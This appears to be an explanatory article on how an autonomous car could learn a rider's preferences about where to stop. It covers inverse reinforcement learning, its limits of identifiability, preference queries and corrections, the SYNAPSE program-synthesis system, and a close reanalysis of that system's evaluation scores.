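After the stop with B occupied, the car is only 59 per cent sure of "door". On some streets, the rider's choice would not change that estimate. If one free place is 5 metres away in the shade and the other is 25 metres away in the sun, a rider with either preference takes the near one 88 per cent of the time, so the car will still be 59 per cent sure whichever place the rider chooses.

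The best street with two free places for telling the two preferences apart has a near place in the sun and a far one in the shade. When the places are 5 and 45 metres away, a "door" rider takes the near one 98 per cent of the time and a "shade" rider 12 per cent. A stop at the near place raises the probability of "door" from 59 to 92 per cent, and a stop in the shade lowers it from 59 to 3 per cent.

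This test gives the wrong answer for Sam. He likes shade but will walk only 30 metres further for it, and here he would have to walk 40, so he takes the sunny place. The car then assigns a 92 per cent probability to his caring only about the door. Bayes' rule can only divide probability among the candidates the car starts with, and neither describes someone who weighs both features. A real system would need candidates with many different weights, and then several moderate gaps between the places would be more useful than one very large gap.

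### What more data wouldn't settle

With enough drives on enough different streets, the car could estimate those weights closely. But it cannot answer some questions however many drives it records, even if the noisy-choice model is exactly right and Armstrong and Mindermann's objection can be set aside.

The simplest ambiguity is the scale of the reward. If a rider never makes mistakes, doubling the value of every place changes nothing they do. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* had to choose among such rewards with a rule of thumb, favouring one that made the observed behaviour win by a wide margin. Mistakes can reveal the scale. Under "door", the rider stops at A about 2.7 times as often as at C, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, which is the difference between their values. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse,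 Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for comparisons, where noisy answers can reveal more than perfect ones because their frequencies show how strong the preference is. Recovering the scale this way requires a great deal of data and noise of exactly the assumed form. It also requires a known β, because doubling every value and halving β gives the same probabilities.

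Skalse and colleagues judge this kind of ambiguity by whether it matters for the intended use. The scale doesn't affect which place is best, but it matters if the car has to weigh the rider's comfort against something outside the reward, such as a higher fare or a delay for the bus behind.

Features that always occur together are a more practical problem. Suppose shade and quiet always occur together on the demonstrated streets, and places with both are worth 2 more than the others. The rider may value shade at 2 and quiet at 0, shade at 0 and quiet at 2, or even shade at 5 and quiet at −3. All three pairs of values fit every drive equally well, but they give a shaded, noisy place on a new street a bonus of 2, 0 and 5 respectively. More drives on the old streets wouldn't help tell them apart, but one drive on a street with noisy shade might.

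The theoretical literature concentrates on an ambiguity that affects how the car drives to its destination. If the reward also gave the rider three points for entering the high street and took them back when the car left it or parked, every complete trip would have the same total as before, ignoring any discount for later rewards. No behaviour could then show whether the points exist. Changing the reward in this way is called potential shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that a person's behaviour in one environment determines the reward only up to shaping, however rich the data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general settings, which can include continuous positions and speeds.

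Shaping is harmless until the environment changes. A learned reward for "turn left here" may include points for the place where the turn leads. If the council changes the road layout, the turn will lead somewhere else, but the reward will still include those points. Skalse and colleagues prove that the learned reward can be almost anything wherever actions have new results, though their proof relies on rewards that may depend on where each action leads. The danger is smaller for the choice of parking place itself, provided that the reward depends only on the place's visible features.

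Watching a person in different environments helps more than collecting more demonstrations in the same one. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a proof that watching a person in two environments, where the same actions have sufficiently different results, identifies the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions for checking whether two environments are different enough, and for when a reward that fits both will produce the best behaviour in a third. It also proves that identification fails when part of the situation, such as the weather, changes regardless of what anyone does. For example, a rider's driving can't show how much they dislike rain itself, because they can't choose whether it rains. The car can't control the rain either, so this missing information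 shouldn't affect how it drives.

These results assume unlimited data. With limited data, *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats exact transfer as unrealistic and aims for a reward that does nearly as well as the true one in new environments. For a rider who has given twenty demonstrations, the shortage of examples is probably a bigger problem than potential shaping.

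### When every example is a good one

Every demonstration ends at a place the rider accepted, so a program that marked the entire street as a good place to stop would fit all of them. The noisy-choice model avoids this mistake by also using the places the rider passed up, which is another reason the choice set matters.

But a place that the rider passed up isn't necessarily bad. Dora chose A over C, but C may still suit her when A is full. Her choice shows that she prefers A, but not which places she would refuse. The car can learn that only if it also records the times she drove on rather than take a free place. It learns even less about places she never visits. Skalse and colleagues show that if a person always acts perfectly, their behaviour reveals almost nothing about the rewards in situations they never enter, except that those rewards aren't high enough to draw them there. If Dora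 never drives into a certain alley, the car can't tell whether she finds it slightly inconvenient or frightening.

Novoseller and colleagues used a program to produce the missing bad examples. They recorded 25 demonstrations of people chopping trees in the video game Minecraft, and had the program attempt the same task from camera images. They assumed that any stretch of human play was better than any stretch of the program's play, and fitted a reward to these comparisons with the same formula that chatbot developers use. Nobody had to answer any questions, and the method performed about as well as the alternatives they tried.

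This is a clever way to teach a skill, but it seems less suitable for teaching someone's preferences. A car that is still learning might park across a pavement, and preferring Dora's stop to that one teaches it nothing about her preferences for doors or shade. Once the car parks as well as she does, the assumption that her stop is always better no longer holds.

### Asking and correcting

The car can also ask the rider to choose between two stops on a screen, where a hidden van can't distort the result. The rider judges the car's behaviour directly, so there is no need to assume that people want a car to do what they would do themselves. But Jeon and colleagues point out that a comparison gives no information about anything the two options share, so if both stops are shaded, the choice can't show whether the rider likes shade.

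Bıyık and colleagues choose each question by how much they expect to learn from it:

expected gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | preference)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is large when the robot can't predict the answer. The subtracted term is large when the person would hesitate whatever their preference. A good question is therefore one the robot can't answer but the person can. In the street scene, with "door" at 59 per cent, asking about the sunny place at 5 metres and the shaded one at 45 is worth about 0.66 bits out of a possible 1. Asking about the shaded place at 5 metres and the sunny one at 25 is worth nothing, just as that choice was in a demonstration.

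Bıyık and colleagues also prove that, in their model, collecting demonstrations before asking questions is at least as informative as the reverse order. A demonstration contains the same information whenever the person gives it, but the robot can ask more informative questions once it has a rough idea of what the person wants. In their simulations, one demonstration and ten questions worked as well as 30 questions alone in a driving task, 35 in a moon-landing game and 20 with a robot arm. With the arm, three demonstrations did worse than one, which Bıyık and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of demonstrating well on it.

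They then asked 15 people to teach a real arm to reach a target while avoiding a block and keeping its hand low. Each person trained it once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 questions. People significantly preferred the combination and thought the resulting robot did the task better. Some of the robots trained only on demonstrations didn't try to reach the target. They had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the block, and in one test the block stood closer than it had in training. Still, people didn't find the combined method easier. The robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question, so 15 questions meant more than 11 minutes of waiting.

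There is a catch in that study for anyone interested in personal preferences, because the experimenters told people what to aim for. Avaei and colleagues criticise earlier work, including a first version of this study, on those grounds, and let their own participants choose what they wanted from a robot arm. Their method uses corrections. The robot plans a movement, the person guides the arm through the whole task the way they want it, and the robot compares the two:

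new weights = old weights + α × (features of the person's movement − features of the robot's plan)

where α sets the size of the step. Applied to parking, with distance in tens of metres, α = 1 and both weights at zero, suppose the car plans to stop at C and the rider takes it to B instead. B is 10 metres further away and shaded, so both weights rise to 1. The car now believes that this rider likes shade and also likes walking.

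On the next street, the car therefore passes a shaded place 5 metres from the door and heads for one that is 25 metres away. The rider corrects it again. Both places are shaded, so the weight on shade stays at 1, while the weight on distance falls from 1 to −1. The second correction separates the effects of shade and distance, which the first had mixed up, and this was possible because the car had acted on its mistake. Avaei and colleagues found that people without expertise could teach the arm their preferences, including how fast it should move, in a few rounds of similar corrections. They also found that the arm could apply those preferences when the start, the goal or the obstacle had moved. However, their engineers had chosen the features in advance, so the arm never had to identify which features a person cared about.

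## How can a few demonstrations and stated reasons become a program?

Avaei and colleagues chose the features for their robot arm in advance. Modak and colleagues' system, SYNAPSE, gets them from the user's words. The user uses a joystick to drive the robot to a place while a camera records, and says or types why the place is good. SYNAPSE turns a few of these drives and reasons into a short program that takes a new camera image and marks where this user would want to stop.

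### What the program has to do

Modak and colleagues define a preference task by three sets: the observations O, the queries Q and the preference values P. For stopping places, an observation is a colour image, a query is one location in that image, and the preference values are "good" and "not good". SYNAPSE has to find a function

π: O × Q → P

that gives this user's answer for any image and any location in it. Applying π to every location in an image produces a mask that covers the good places. The definition also allows longer lists of values, such as good, neutral and bad, but the experiments used only two.

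A program of this kind classifies places but, unlike a reward function, does not rank them. If A and C are both close enough to the door for Dora, the program marks both as good, and the car needs another rule to choose between them.

The programs use a very small language. A program is either a preference value or a rule of the form

if (condition) then (program) else (program)

Each branch is itself a program, so rules can contain other rules, as in a decision tree. A condition combines simple statements with "and", "or" and "not". One such statement might be "this location is at least 3 metres from the nearest car".

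The words available for these statements come from a concept library, which starts with arithmetic, pretrained vision models, and the geometry that converts a point in the image into a position on the ground. The library grows as the user explains new concepts. Researchers call this kind of design neuro-symbolic because it uses neural networks to recognise the objects and readable rules to make the decision.

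### Finding the concepts in a sentence

In Modak and colleagues' main example, the user likes a place because it is on the sidewalk, far from a person and a car, and "not in the way". A language model picks out the entities (the sidewalk, the person and the car) and the relations, or predicates ("is on", "is far" and "in way").

SYNAPSE adds new entities to the library without asking about them, on the assumption that a modern vision-language model can find anything the user can name. This was not quite true in the experiments, because general-purpose vision models were poor at distinguishing types of ground. Modak and colleagues had to train a separate terrain model on their own images to detect even "sidewalk", the first entity in the example.

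Two people can mean different things by a relation such as "far", so if a relation is missing from the library, SYNAPSE prompts the user to explain it and runs the whole learning procedure again on the answer. For example, a user might explain that "in the way" means in front of an entrance or in the middle of a path. If the explanation contains another unknown relation, SYNAPSE prompts the user about that too, and it returns to the original preference once the library has everything it needs. SYNAPSE can also request new drives at this stage, but in the experiments it requested only an explanation by default, to save the user effort.

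The user has to explain "in the way" only once, because the library keeps the definition. But a growing library may become harder for the language model to use, as *SkillComposer* (2026) notes of its robot-programming system, which saves reusable pieces of the programs its users accept. The paper proposes retrieving only the pieces relevant to each request. A car taught a dozen concepts probably won't have this problem, but a household robot with years of explanations might.

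### Writing the sketch

Once the library is complete, the language model writes a program sketch, which has the structure of the program but leaves its numbers blank. It does this in two steps. It first translates the user's reason into a logical formula Φ and a preference value r. In the example, these are

Φ = on(sidewalk) and far(person) and far(car) and not in_way, r = good

The formula is in conjunctive normal form, meaning that it is a list of requirements joined by "and", where each requirement may offer alternatives joined by "or". The language model then revises the previous sketch so that it returns r whenever Φ is true. Modak and colleagues found that this worked better than giving the model everything at once and asking for a new sketch. In simplified form, the result might be:

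```
if on(sidewalk) and distance(person) ≥ ?
   and distance(car) ≥ ? and not in_way:
    good
else:
    not good
```

Each new drive revises the sketch from the previous drive, so the order of the drives could affect the final program. Modak and colleagues tried different orders and found that the effect faded after about 12 demonstrations.

Incomplete reasons are harder to handle. Suppose Sam parks under a tree and says only that the place is good because it is shaded. A sketch that returns "good" whenever Φ is true must then accept every shaded place, including one in the middle of a junction. Sam obviously meant that this place was shaded and was also an ordinary place to stop. A capable language model will probably add the missing requirements, but it will base them on its estimate of what people usually want rather than on information from Sam.

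### Filling in the numbers

Suppose a rider's reasons produce a simpler sketch, in which a place is good if the door is at most *a* metres away and the nearest car is at least *b* metres away. The rider has driven to two good places and one bad one.

| Distance to door | Distance to nearest car | Rider's verdict | What the verdict requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 4 m | good | a ≥ 6 and b ≤ 4 |
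| 9 m | 3 m | good | a ≥ 9 and b ≤ 3 |
| 14 m | 5 m | bad | a < 14 or b > 5 |

The vision models measure the distances in each recording. SYNAPSE substitutes these distances into the sketch, a step called partial evaluation, which leaves a and b as the only unknowns. SYNAPSE then joins the requirements from all the drives into one formula and passes it to a constraint solver, a program that searches for numbers that make a formula true.

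Here b can be at most 3, so the bad place must be bad because of its distance from the door. This means a must be less than 14, and any value from 9 up to that limit works. Only the rejected place sets this limit, so the rider's simple label, "bad", gives the car more information than a record of driving alone would.

The three drives don't settle whether a free place 12 metres from the door, with no car near it, is acceptable. The program rejects it if a is 10 and accepts it if a is 13, and both values fit all three drives. An ordinary solver returns whichever solution it finds. Nikolaj Bjørner, who worked on the solver that SYNAPSE uses, raised this general problem in the abstract of a talk for CSTVA (2014), a workshop on constraint solving in software testing. He noted that arbitrary values are often not enough, because many users want the best solution by some standard.

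One such standard is to stay as far as possible from the known cases, which here gives a = 11.5. This is a sensible guess, but it would reject the place at 12 metres without any evidence that the rider dislikes it.

The car could keep all the possibilities instead. *MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2024) uses a language model to help maintain a probability distribution over possible preferences, and updates it with language and more conventional feedback. If the car treats every value of a between 9 and 14 as equally likely, the place at 12 metres has a 40 per cent chance of being acceptable. The car can then choose a place at 8 metres if there is one, and risk the one at 12 metres only if there isn't.

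It could also ask the rider whether a place at 11.5 metres is acceptable. Either answer halves the gap between 9 and 14 metres, and three questions, each about the midpoint of the remaining gap, shrink it from 5 metres to about 60 centimetres. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2025) combines such yes-or-no questions with comparisons between two options. A comparison alone may not show where the limit is, since a rider who prefers 9 metres to 12 may accept both. But if the rider always prefers acceptable places to unacceptable ones, and prefers the place at 12 metres to one they have already accepted, then the place at 12 metres must be acceptable too.

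### When the drives contradict each other

The rider now rejects a place that is 8 metres from the door and 4 metres from the nearest car. A rule that rejects this place needs a < 8 or b > 4, but no values of a and b fit all four drives. The rejected place is closer to the door and further from other cars than the place at 9 metres that the rider liked, so any rule of this form that accepts the place at 9 metres must also accept the one at 8.

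According to the published code, SYNAPSE uses an earlier method to fill in the numbers in its programs. Holtz, Guha and Biswas designed that method to learn when a soccer robot should chase, intercept or kick the ball (*Robot Action Selection Learning via Layered Dimension Informed Program Synthesis*, 2020). Given a sketch and some positive and negative examples, it either finds numbers that fit every example or determines that none exist. If none exist, it tries other features, skipping combinations that make no physical sense, such as comparing a distance with a speed. It needed about a hundredth as many examples as a neural network.

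Trying other features is reasonable when every example is correct, but with real drives it can produce a program that fits the rider's mistakes. Some feature will almost always separate the place at 8 metres from the others, even if it is only a red car in the background. SYNAPSE takes its features from the user's reasons and handles contradictions with a MaxSMT solver, which satisfies as many parts of the formula as it can.

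Counting each drive as one constraint, the best possible score is three out of four. Two quite different settings achieve it.

| Setting | a | b | Drive it contradicts | A place 8.5 m from the door, 5 m from a car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer walk | 9 to under 14 | at most 3 | 8 m, bad | good |
| Shorter walk | 6 to under 8 | at most 4 | 9 m, good | not good |

Maximising the count does not favour either setting, so the choice depends on how the solver happens to search. The same evidence could therefore give the rider a car that accepts the place at 8.5 metres or one that rejects it.

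Several things could explain the rejected place. The rider may have misspoken, in which case the car should ignore the drive. The depth estimate may have been wrong and the door really 18 metres away, in which case someone should fix the measurement. The rider may have hurt an ankle since the earlier drives and no longer want to walk as far. Or there may have been bins next to the place, in which case the sketch is missing a condition. The solver can't tell these explanations apart, because it receives only the numbers, which are the same in every case.

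The rider's reason is more useful here than another drive. If the rider says "because of the bins", the language model can add a condition about bins so that all four drives fit. If the rider says "too far from the door", the contradiction is real, and it would be worth asking again about the place at 9 metres.

### Weights and smaller changes

The solver can also treat some drives as more important than others. *νZ* (Bjørner, Phan and Fleckenstein, 2015) uses the term "soft constraint" for a requirement that the solver may break. Each soft constraint has a weight of 1 unless someone sets a different value, and the solver maximises the total weight of the constraints it satisfies. If the latest drive has a weight of 2, the shorter walk scores 4 and the longer walk scores 3, so they no longer tie. But someone has to decide to give the latest drive more weight, and nothing in the recordings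 justifies that decision.

Another way to break the tie is to change the program as little as possible. Holtz, Guha and Biswas (2018), in *Interactive Robot Transition Repair With SMT*, used this approach to correct a soccer robot. An engineer marks a few moments at which the robot did the wrong thing and states what it should have done. The solver then minimises

H × (number of corrections it breaks) + (total change in the numbers)

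where H is the penalty for breaking a correction. In one test, this raised the success rate of a simulated attacker from 44 to 89 per cent. An exhaustive search achieved the same result but took 1,300 hours of processor time instead of 10 milliseconds.

Suppose the car started with a = 11 and b = 2, which fitted the first three drives, and it treats every drive as a correction. Keeping these numbers contradicts the new verdict and incurs a penalty of H. Lowering a to just under 8 satisfies the new verdict but contradicts the verdict on the place at 9 metres, so the penalty is H plus slightly more than 3. The car therefore keeps its numbers. If the rider then rejects another place, 8.5 metres from the door and 4 metres from a car, the penalty for keeping them rises to 2H, while the penalty for lowering a is still H plus slightly more than 3. The car will then lower a only if H is greater than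 about 3.

The rule makes sense for a robot that already worked well before the correction, but it makes the car slow to correct itself when it was wrong from the start. The right value of H is also unclear. Engineers can test different values on a soccer robot by checking how often it scores, but they have no comparable test for one rider's taste in parking places.

### Limits that aren't sharp

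All these methods assume a sharp limit, so a place at 8.9 metres is good and one at 9.1 is not. People are rarely that exact. Modak and colleagues say that SYNAPSE can compensate for slight inconsistencies, but that handling noise properly would require a probabilistic version.

Two of them had already worked on something close to it. Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Programmatic Imitation Learning from Unlabeled and Noisy Demonstrations*, replace each sharp limit with a gradual one. For the distance to the door, this could be

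P(close enough) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − distance) / s))

where s is the width of the uncertain zone. A place exactly a metres away then has an even chance of being close enough. If s is 1 metre, the chance is 73 per cent for a place 1 metre inside the limit and 27 per cent for one 1 metre outside it.

Leaving the other cars aside, the value of a that makes the rider's four verdicts most likely is about 8.6 metres. This would be a poor sharp limit, because it contradicts both the good place at 9 metres and the bad one at 8. With a gradual limit, both are close decisions that could have gone either way. The fourth drive lowers the chance that the place at 12 metres is acceptable from 40 per cent to about 3 per cent. That is a large change to base on one drive, and it depends on the assumed s. Xin and colleagues' method also estimates the sharpness of each limit from the demonstrations. It penalises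 longer programs, which makes it less likely to add a condition about red cars.

The demonstrations included ten drives between stop signs, some with gentle acceleration and braking and others harsher. The method learned one probabilistic program to cover them all, which is a good way to handle one inconsistent driver. But if a gentle driver and a harsh driver had each contributed five drives, the method would have treated their different tastes as noise, the same mistake as pooling Dora's and Sam's parking places.

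### Who can read the program?

A finished program can contain a line such as "distance to car ≥ 3". An engineer can change the 3 to a 2 without retraining, and can predict what the change will do. Holtz and colleagues found that a few corrections were enough to make soccer programs learned in simulation work almost as well on real robots.

The program also makes mistakes easier to trace. If the car marks a spot in the road as good, an engineer can work backwards from that answer through each condition that produced it. The fault lies with the terrain model if the program classified the spot as sidewalk, but if it classified the ground correctly and still accepted the spot, the sketch is missing a requirement. Modak and colleagues demonstrate this check by comparing a wrong mask with the output of each part of the program.

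A user can easily understand a name like "distance to person" in the program, but not the neural network that finds the person. The program also doesn't show the settings and prompts chosen to make that detection work well. Modak and colleagues acknowledge that SYNAPSE depends heavily on its vision models, and that good performance required careful settings and clever prompting. They got the best results by setting detection thresholds separately for different objects, for example 0.25 for a person and 0.5 for a wall. A single threshold for all objects worked fine, but less well.

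In *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025), Kim, He and colleagues tried to make programs understandable to people who don't code. Their users put on a mixed-reality headset and acted out a soccer tactic while explaining it. One tactic was to draw a defender to the side of the field, then pass if the defender followed and shoot if not. A large vision-language model turned the recording into a program. The system then showed a diagram of the decisions and acted out the tactic with its own narration. The user corrected it by speaking and demonstrating again.

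Twenty people without programming experience used the system and successfully refined the programs to match what they meant. A car could similarly show a rider a few streets, with marks where it would stop and why. A rider who would never read "b ≤ 3" might immediately notice that the car is avoiding places next to parked cars for no good reason.

SYNAPSE keeps all the earlier drives and checks each revised program against them, which prevents a new reason from undoing an old one unnoticed. It also gives old and new drives equal weight. Modak and colleagues list this as a limitation, because a person's preferences can change, and they suggest giving more weight to recent drives. It is common to assume that preferences are stable. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), which infers what it calls an "explanation program" from a few robot demonstrations, assumes that they all express one intention.

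### Is the stated reason the real one?

Asking people to explain their demonstrations is useful. Kim and colleagues point out that narration clarifies the intention behind a movement, and the movement connects the words to the physical world. In SYNAPSE, the stated reason determines the structure of the program, and the drives determine only its numbers. This is why it can learn from so few drives, but it also makes a wrong reason very hard to correct.

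Modak and colleagues acknowledge that SYNAPSE depends on the quality of what the user says. A follow-up question can usually fix a vague reason, but a clear reason that is wrong is harder to fix. People may give the reason that is easiest to put into words, or one that sounds more respectable than the truth. Someone who says "it's quieter here" may really want to avoid being seen by the neighbours arriving by taxi. People may also sincerely believe an explanation that has little to do with their choice.

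The drives can sometimes expose a wrong reason. Suppose a rider says that being close to the door matters, but is happy with stops 6, 18 and 31 metres away. The solver has to set the limit to at least 31 metres, and the resulting program accepts most of the street. A condition that rules out almost nothing suggests that the rider is choosing by something else. A large number of contradicted drives would suggest the same, so it would be useful for the car to report both problems to the rider instead of only returning the best fit.

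This check fails if the stated reason and the real one always fit the same places, as when the shady places are also the quiet ones. If Sam says "shade" but wants quiet, the program will still be easy to read, and he will probably approve it because it matches what he said.

The car could find a shaded but noisy place in advance and show it to Sam, along with a quiet place in the sun. He could choose one without explaining why. If he chooses the sunny place, the car should ask him about noise before it uses the program again.

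## How well did the learned programs pick stopping places?

A program can fit all of a person's drives and reasons and still mark the wrong places on a new street. To find out how often this happens, Modak and colleagues labelled the good stopping places, pixel by pixel, in 815 images from around the University of Texas campus in Austin. The images cover three questions: where a robot should pull over in an emergency, where an autonomous taxi should drop off a passenger, and where an autonomous car should park. The first two have 375 images each, but parking has only 65.

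The labels for each question follow a single intended preference, so the main test shows only whether SYNAPSE can learn one preference. A much smaller study looked at whether it can learn separate preferences for people like Dora and Sam.

Modak and colleagues split the emergency and drop-off images into a training set, a test set from the same part of campus and a test set from a different part. Parking has no same-area test set. The images from the different part of campus are an out-of-distribution test, meaning they show places unlike those in the training data. The test is fairly mild, since two parts of one campus probably have similar pavements, buildings and weather.

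SYNAPSE learned the emergency concept from 29 drives with stated reasons, while the neural networks it was compared with learned from 224 labelled images. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because each image came with a label for every pixel, whereas a drive shows only where one person stopped and why. However, the 29 drives don't include the campus images that Modak and colleagues used to train SYNAPSE's terrain model. They also trained four versions of SegFormer, a standard network for dividing images into regions, on 29 images each. These versions scored between 55 and 64 per cent on the whole emergency set, compared with 76 for SYNAPSE.

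### What the headline scores measure

Those percentages are mean IoU, which averages the IoU for good places and the IoU for everywhere else.

For example, an image might have 10,000 pixels, 300 of them labelled good. A program might mark 300 pixels as good and get 200 of them right. The program and the labels then have 200 good pixels in common, out of 400 marked good in at least one of them, so the IoU for good places is 50 per cent. They have 9,600 pixels that are not good in common, out of 9,800 marked that way in at least one, so the IoU for those is 98 per cent. The mean is 74 per cent, almost exactly SYNAPSE's score for emergency stops in the other area.

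| Task, other area | SYNAPSE | "Closest baseline" in the paper's text | Best baseline in its full tables | Actual lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | 74.07 | 57.42 | 63.65 (NS-CL) | about 10 points |
| Taxi drop-off | 80.72 | 55.04 | about 64 (NS-CL) | about 17 points |
| Parking | 62.76 | 52.91 | 57.32 (DinoV2-b) | about 5 points |

The paper's text compares SYNAPSE only with the SegFormer networks, over which it leads by 17, 26 and 10 points. The full tables include stronger competitors: NS-CL, an earlier neuro-symbolic system that learns concepts from questions and answers about pictures, and DinoV2, a family of pretrained image networks. SYNAPSE still comes first on all three tasks, but its lead shrinks by over a third for emergency stops and drop-offs, and by almost half for parking.

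### A program that marks nothing

In the example above, a program that marked no places as good would score 0 per cent for good places and 97 per cent for the rest. Its mean score would be 48.5 per cent, although the program would be useless to a rider.

The real images seem to be similar. Modak and colleagues put the good pixels at roughly 10 per cent of the total, but their own results suggest fewer. Let T be the share of pixels that SYNAPSE correctly marks as good, N the share it correctly leaves out and E the share it gets wrong. For emergency stops in the other area,

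T / (T + E) = 0.5018, N / (N + E) = 0.9796, T + N + E = 1

Solving these gives about 2 per cent each for T and E. The good pixels are T plus the part of E that the program missed, so they make up between 2 and 4 per cent of the images. A program that marks nothing would score between 48 and 49. The same calculation for drop-off and parking gives results within a point of that range. These figures assume that Modak and colleagues pooled the pixels from every image before dividing. If they averaged image by image, the numbers would change somewhat.

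So a mean of 50 on this test is hardly better than the score for a blank answer. The SegFormer network scored 52.91 on parking, only about 4 points better than a blank answer. Modak and colleagues acknowledge that the imbalance makes the "not good" class much easier to learn, and they report the scores for the two classes separately. The score for good places is more useful to a rider.

| Good places only, other area | SYNAPSE | NS-CL | Best SegFormer |
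|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | 50.18 | 30.18 | 19.04 |
| Taxi drop-off | 63.13 | 31.01 | 15.94 |
| Parking | 27.24 | 5.28 | 8.13 |

Every score is lower on this measure, but SYNAPSE's lead over NS-CL is larger, at 20 points for emergency stops and 32 for drop-offs. The mean roughly halves such gaps because nearly every method does well on the other of the two scores it averages.

Parking is the exception. DinoV2-g, a larger version of DinoV2-b, reached 22.36 for good places, only 5 points behind SYNAPSE. With a test set drawn from 65 images, that gap is too small to show that the program is better. Parking spaces also seem to take up less of each image than the other good places do, which makes a high overlap harder to achieve.

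An IoU of 50 per cent is better than it sounds. If a program marks as much area as the labels do, as in the example, then two thirds of the area it marks is good. On the same assumption, the share is 77 per cent for drop-offs and 43 per cent for parking. Small shifts also lower IoU sharply. A program that marks a strip of pavement 2 metres wide, but half a metre too far to one side, gets an IoU of only 60 per cent. A taxi needs only one good place to stop, so it could aim for the middle of the largest marked area and would probably do better than these figures suggest. But it could do worse if the program's errors were whole patches in the wrong place, because IoU does not distinguish a patch in the road from a slightly wide border of the same area.

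### Moving to another part of campus

The best evidence for SYNAPSE is that its scores fell little or not at all when the surroundings changed. For emergency stops, its good-place score was 57 per cent on the training images, 54 on the same-area test and 50 in the other area. The larger SegFormer network without depth information fell from 52 to 44 to 19. For drop-offs, SYNAPSE rose slightly from 61 to 63, while the same network fell from 57 to 16.

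On the training images, the networks were competitive with SYNAPSE, and one beat it on parking by 44 per cent to 39. They had evidently learned something about the part of campus they had seen, but much of it didn't apply elsewhere. A likely explanation is that SYNAPSE's conditions concern things like pavements and distances to people, which mean the same on every street, while a network can also rely on the colour of a particular wall. An inferred reward has the same advantage over a copied drive. The advantage depends on the vision models still working in the new place, and Austin's other streets may not have been a hard test of that.

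### Which parts of the method mattered

Modak and colleagues removed or replaced parts of SYNAPSE and scored the results on all the emergency images.

| Version | Mean IoU |
|---|---|
| Full system | 76.11 |
| Language model guesses what new relations mean instead of asking | 64.11 |
| Language model writes the sketch in one step, from basic functions only | 60.74 |
| One step, but with the concepts the full system had already learned | 68.86 |
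| PaLM 2 in place of GPT-4 | 71.62 |
| StarCoder in place of GPT-4 | 63.62 |
| A different object detector (two tried) | 73.41 and 70.17 |

These differences are larger than they look, because a blank answer, with nothing marked, scores about 48. Going from 76 to 64 removes over two fifths of the system's advantage over a blank answer.

Writing the sketch in one step loses 15 points. Supplying the learned concepts recovers 8 of them, so the other 7 are presumably lost by skipping the step that turns the user's reason into a logical formula. A current language model might well write a good sketch in one step, so that 7-point loss may be out of date, as may the gap between GPT-4 and StarCoder. The loss from not asking the user should last longer, because even a better language model can't infer from the word "far" what distance this user means.

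The finished programs process about one image per second. A car doing 30 kilometres an hour covers roughly 8 metres in that time. This rate is acceptable for choosing a stopping place further up the street, but much too slow for avoiding someone who steps off the kerb, so a separate system would have to do that.

### Did people get their own preferences?

Modak and colleagues also tested SYNAPSE on laying a dinner table, using one photograph and one explanation for each of five practice arrangements. Ten people rated the results on a 10-point scale, and SYNAPSE averaged 2.7 points higher than the baseline. Ratings avoid the problems of counting pixels, because people judge the table itself. But nearly everyone may give a neat table a high rating, so higher ratings don't necessarily show that SYNAPSE learned one person's preferences better.

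Testing one person's program against another person's labels gives better evidence. Modak and colleagues report that each person's own program suited them best. An early version of their paper gives results for three people, who each supplied 10 to 15 demonstrations of emergency stops and then labelled 15 new images.

| Whose labels | Mean IoU of their own program | Mean IoU of the other two people's programs |
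|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 76.85 | 65.66 and 65.46 |
| Person 2 | 73.75 | 66.29 and 68.97 |
| Person 3 | 73.82 | 67.74 and 69.28 |

The programs differed in their numbers and in some of their concepts, such as what counts as "next to" something. Each person's own program came first in all three rows, but this would happen about once in 27 tries if the programs were interchangeable, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong. For persons 2 and 3, the lead over the next-best program is less than 5 points on 15 images. The order of the drives also adds noise, since its effect on the program fades only after about 12 demonstrations and some participants may have given fewer. All three participants came from the researchers' own laboratory, so they probably knew better than most people how to explain what they wanted to a robot.

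In the right-hand column, someone else's program averages about 67, against 75 for a person's own and perhaps 48 for marking nothing. So about 70 per cent of a program's gain over marking nothing remains when someone else uses it. This makes sense for emergencies, when almost everyone wants the robot out of the way and off the road. Dora and Sam would presumably differ more about where a taxi should drop them, but the published comparison between people covers only emergency stops.

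### How well do newer models see places?

One of the baselines was GPT-4V, a 2023 model. It labelled a grid of 20 by 20 squares because it couldn't label every pixel, and Modak and colleagues reduced the correct labels to the same grid. For emergency stops in the other area, it scored 2.7 per cent for good places and 58 per cent for the rest. If good places fill 3 per cent of the grid, marking two fifths of the squares at random would score about 2.9 and 59 per cent, so GPT-4V did no better than chance.

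Giving GPT-4V a description of the learned program slightly raised its mean score but lowered its score for good places from 2.7 to 2.6. With VisProg, a system in which a language model writes short programs that call vision tools, the description lowered the mean from 45 to 42 but raised the score for good places from 5 to 7. The mean alone is therefore a misleading measure of whether the description helped either system find good places.

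Models have become far better at this kind of task since then. *ACE-Brain-0.6* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested several on Where2Place, where a model must point to free space that matches a description. GPT-5.5 scored 45 out of 100, while GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both scored 71. Wang and colleagues also trained a much smaller open model on about 1.5 million examples of locating things in images, and it scored 81.

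Astra still made mistakes that would matter for a taxi. Asked where there was free space in front of a steamer, it pointed to a cutting board to the right of the steamer. A car that made the same mistake with "in front of the entrance" might stop at the building next door. Wang and colleagues also note that their own free-space training data mark areas that are empty in a flat image, but don't show whether anything would fit there. For example, a gap between two parked cars can look empty but be a metre too short for the taxi.

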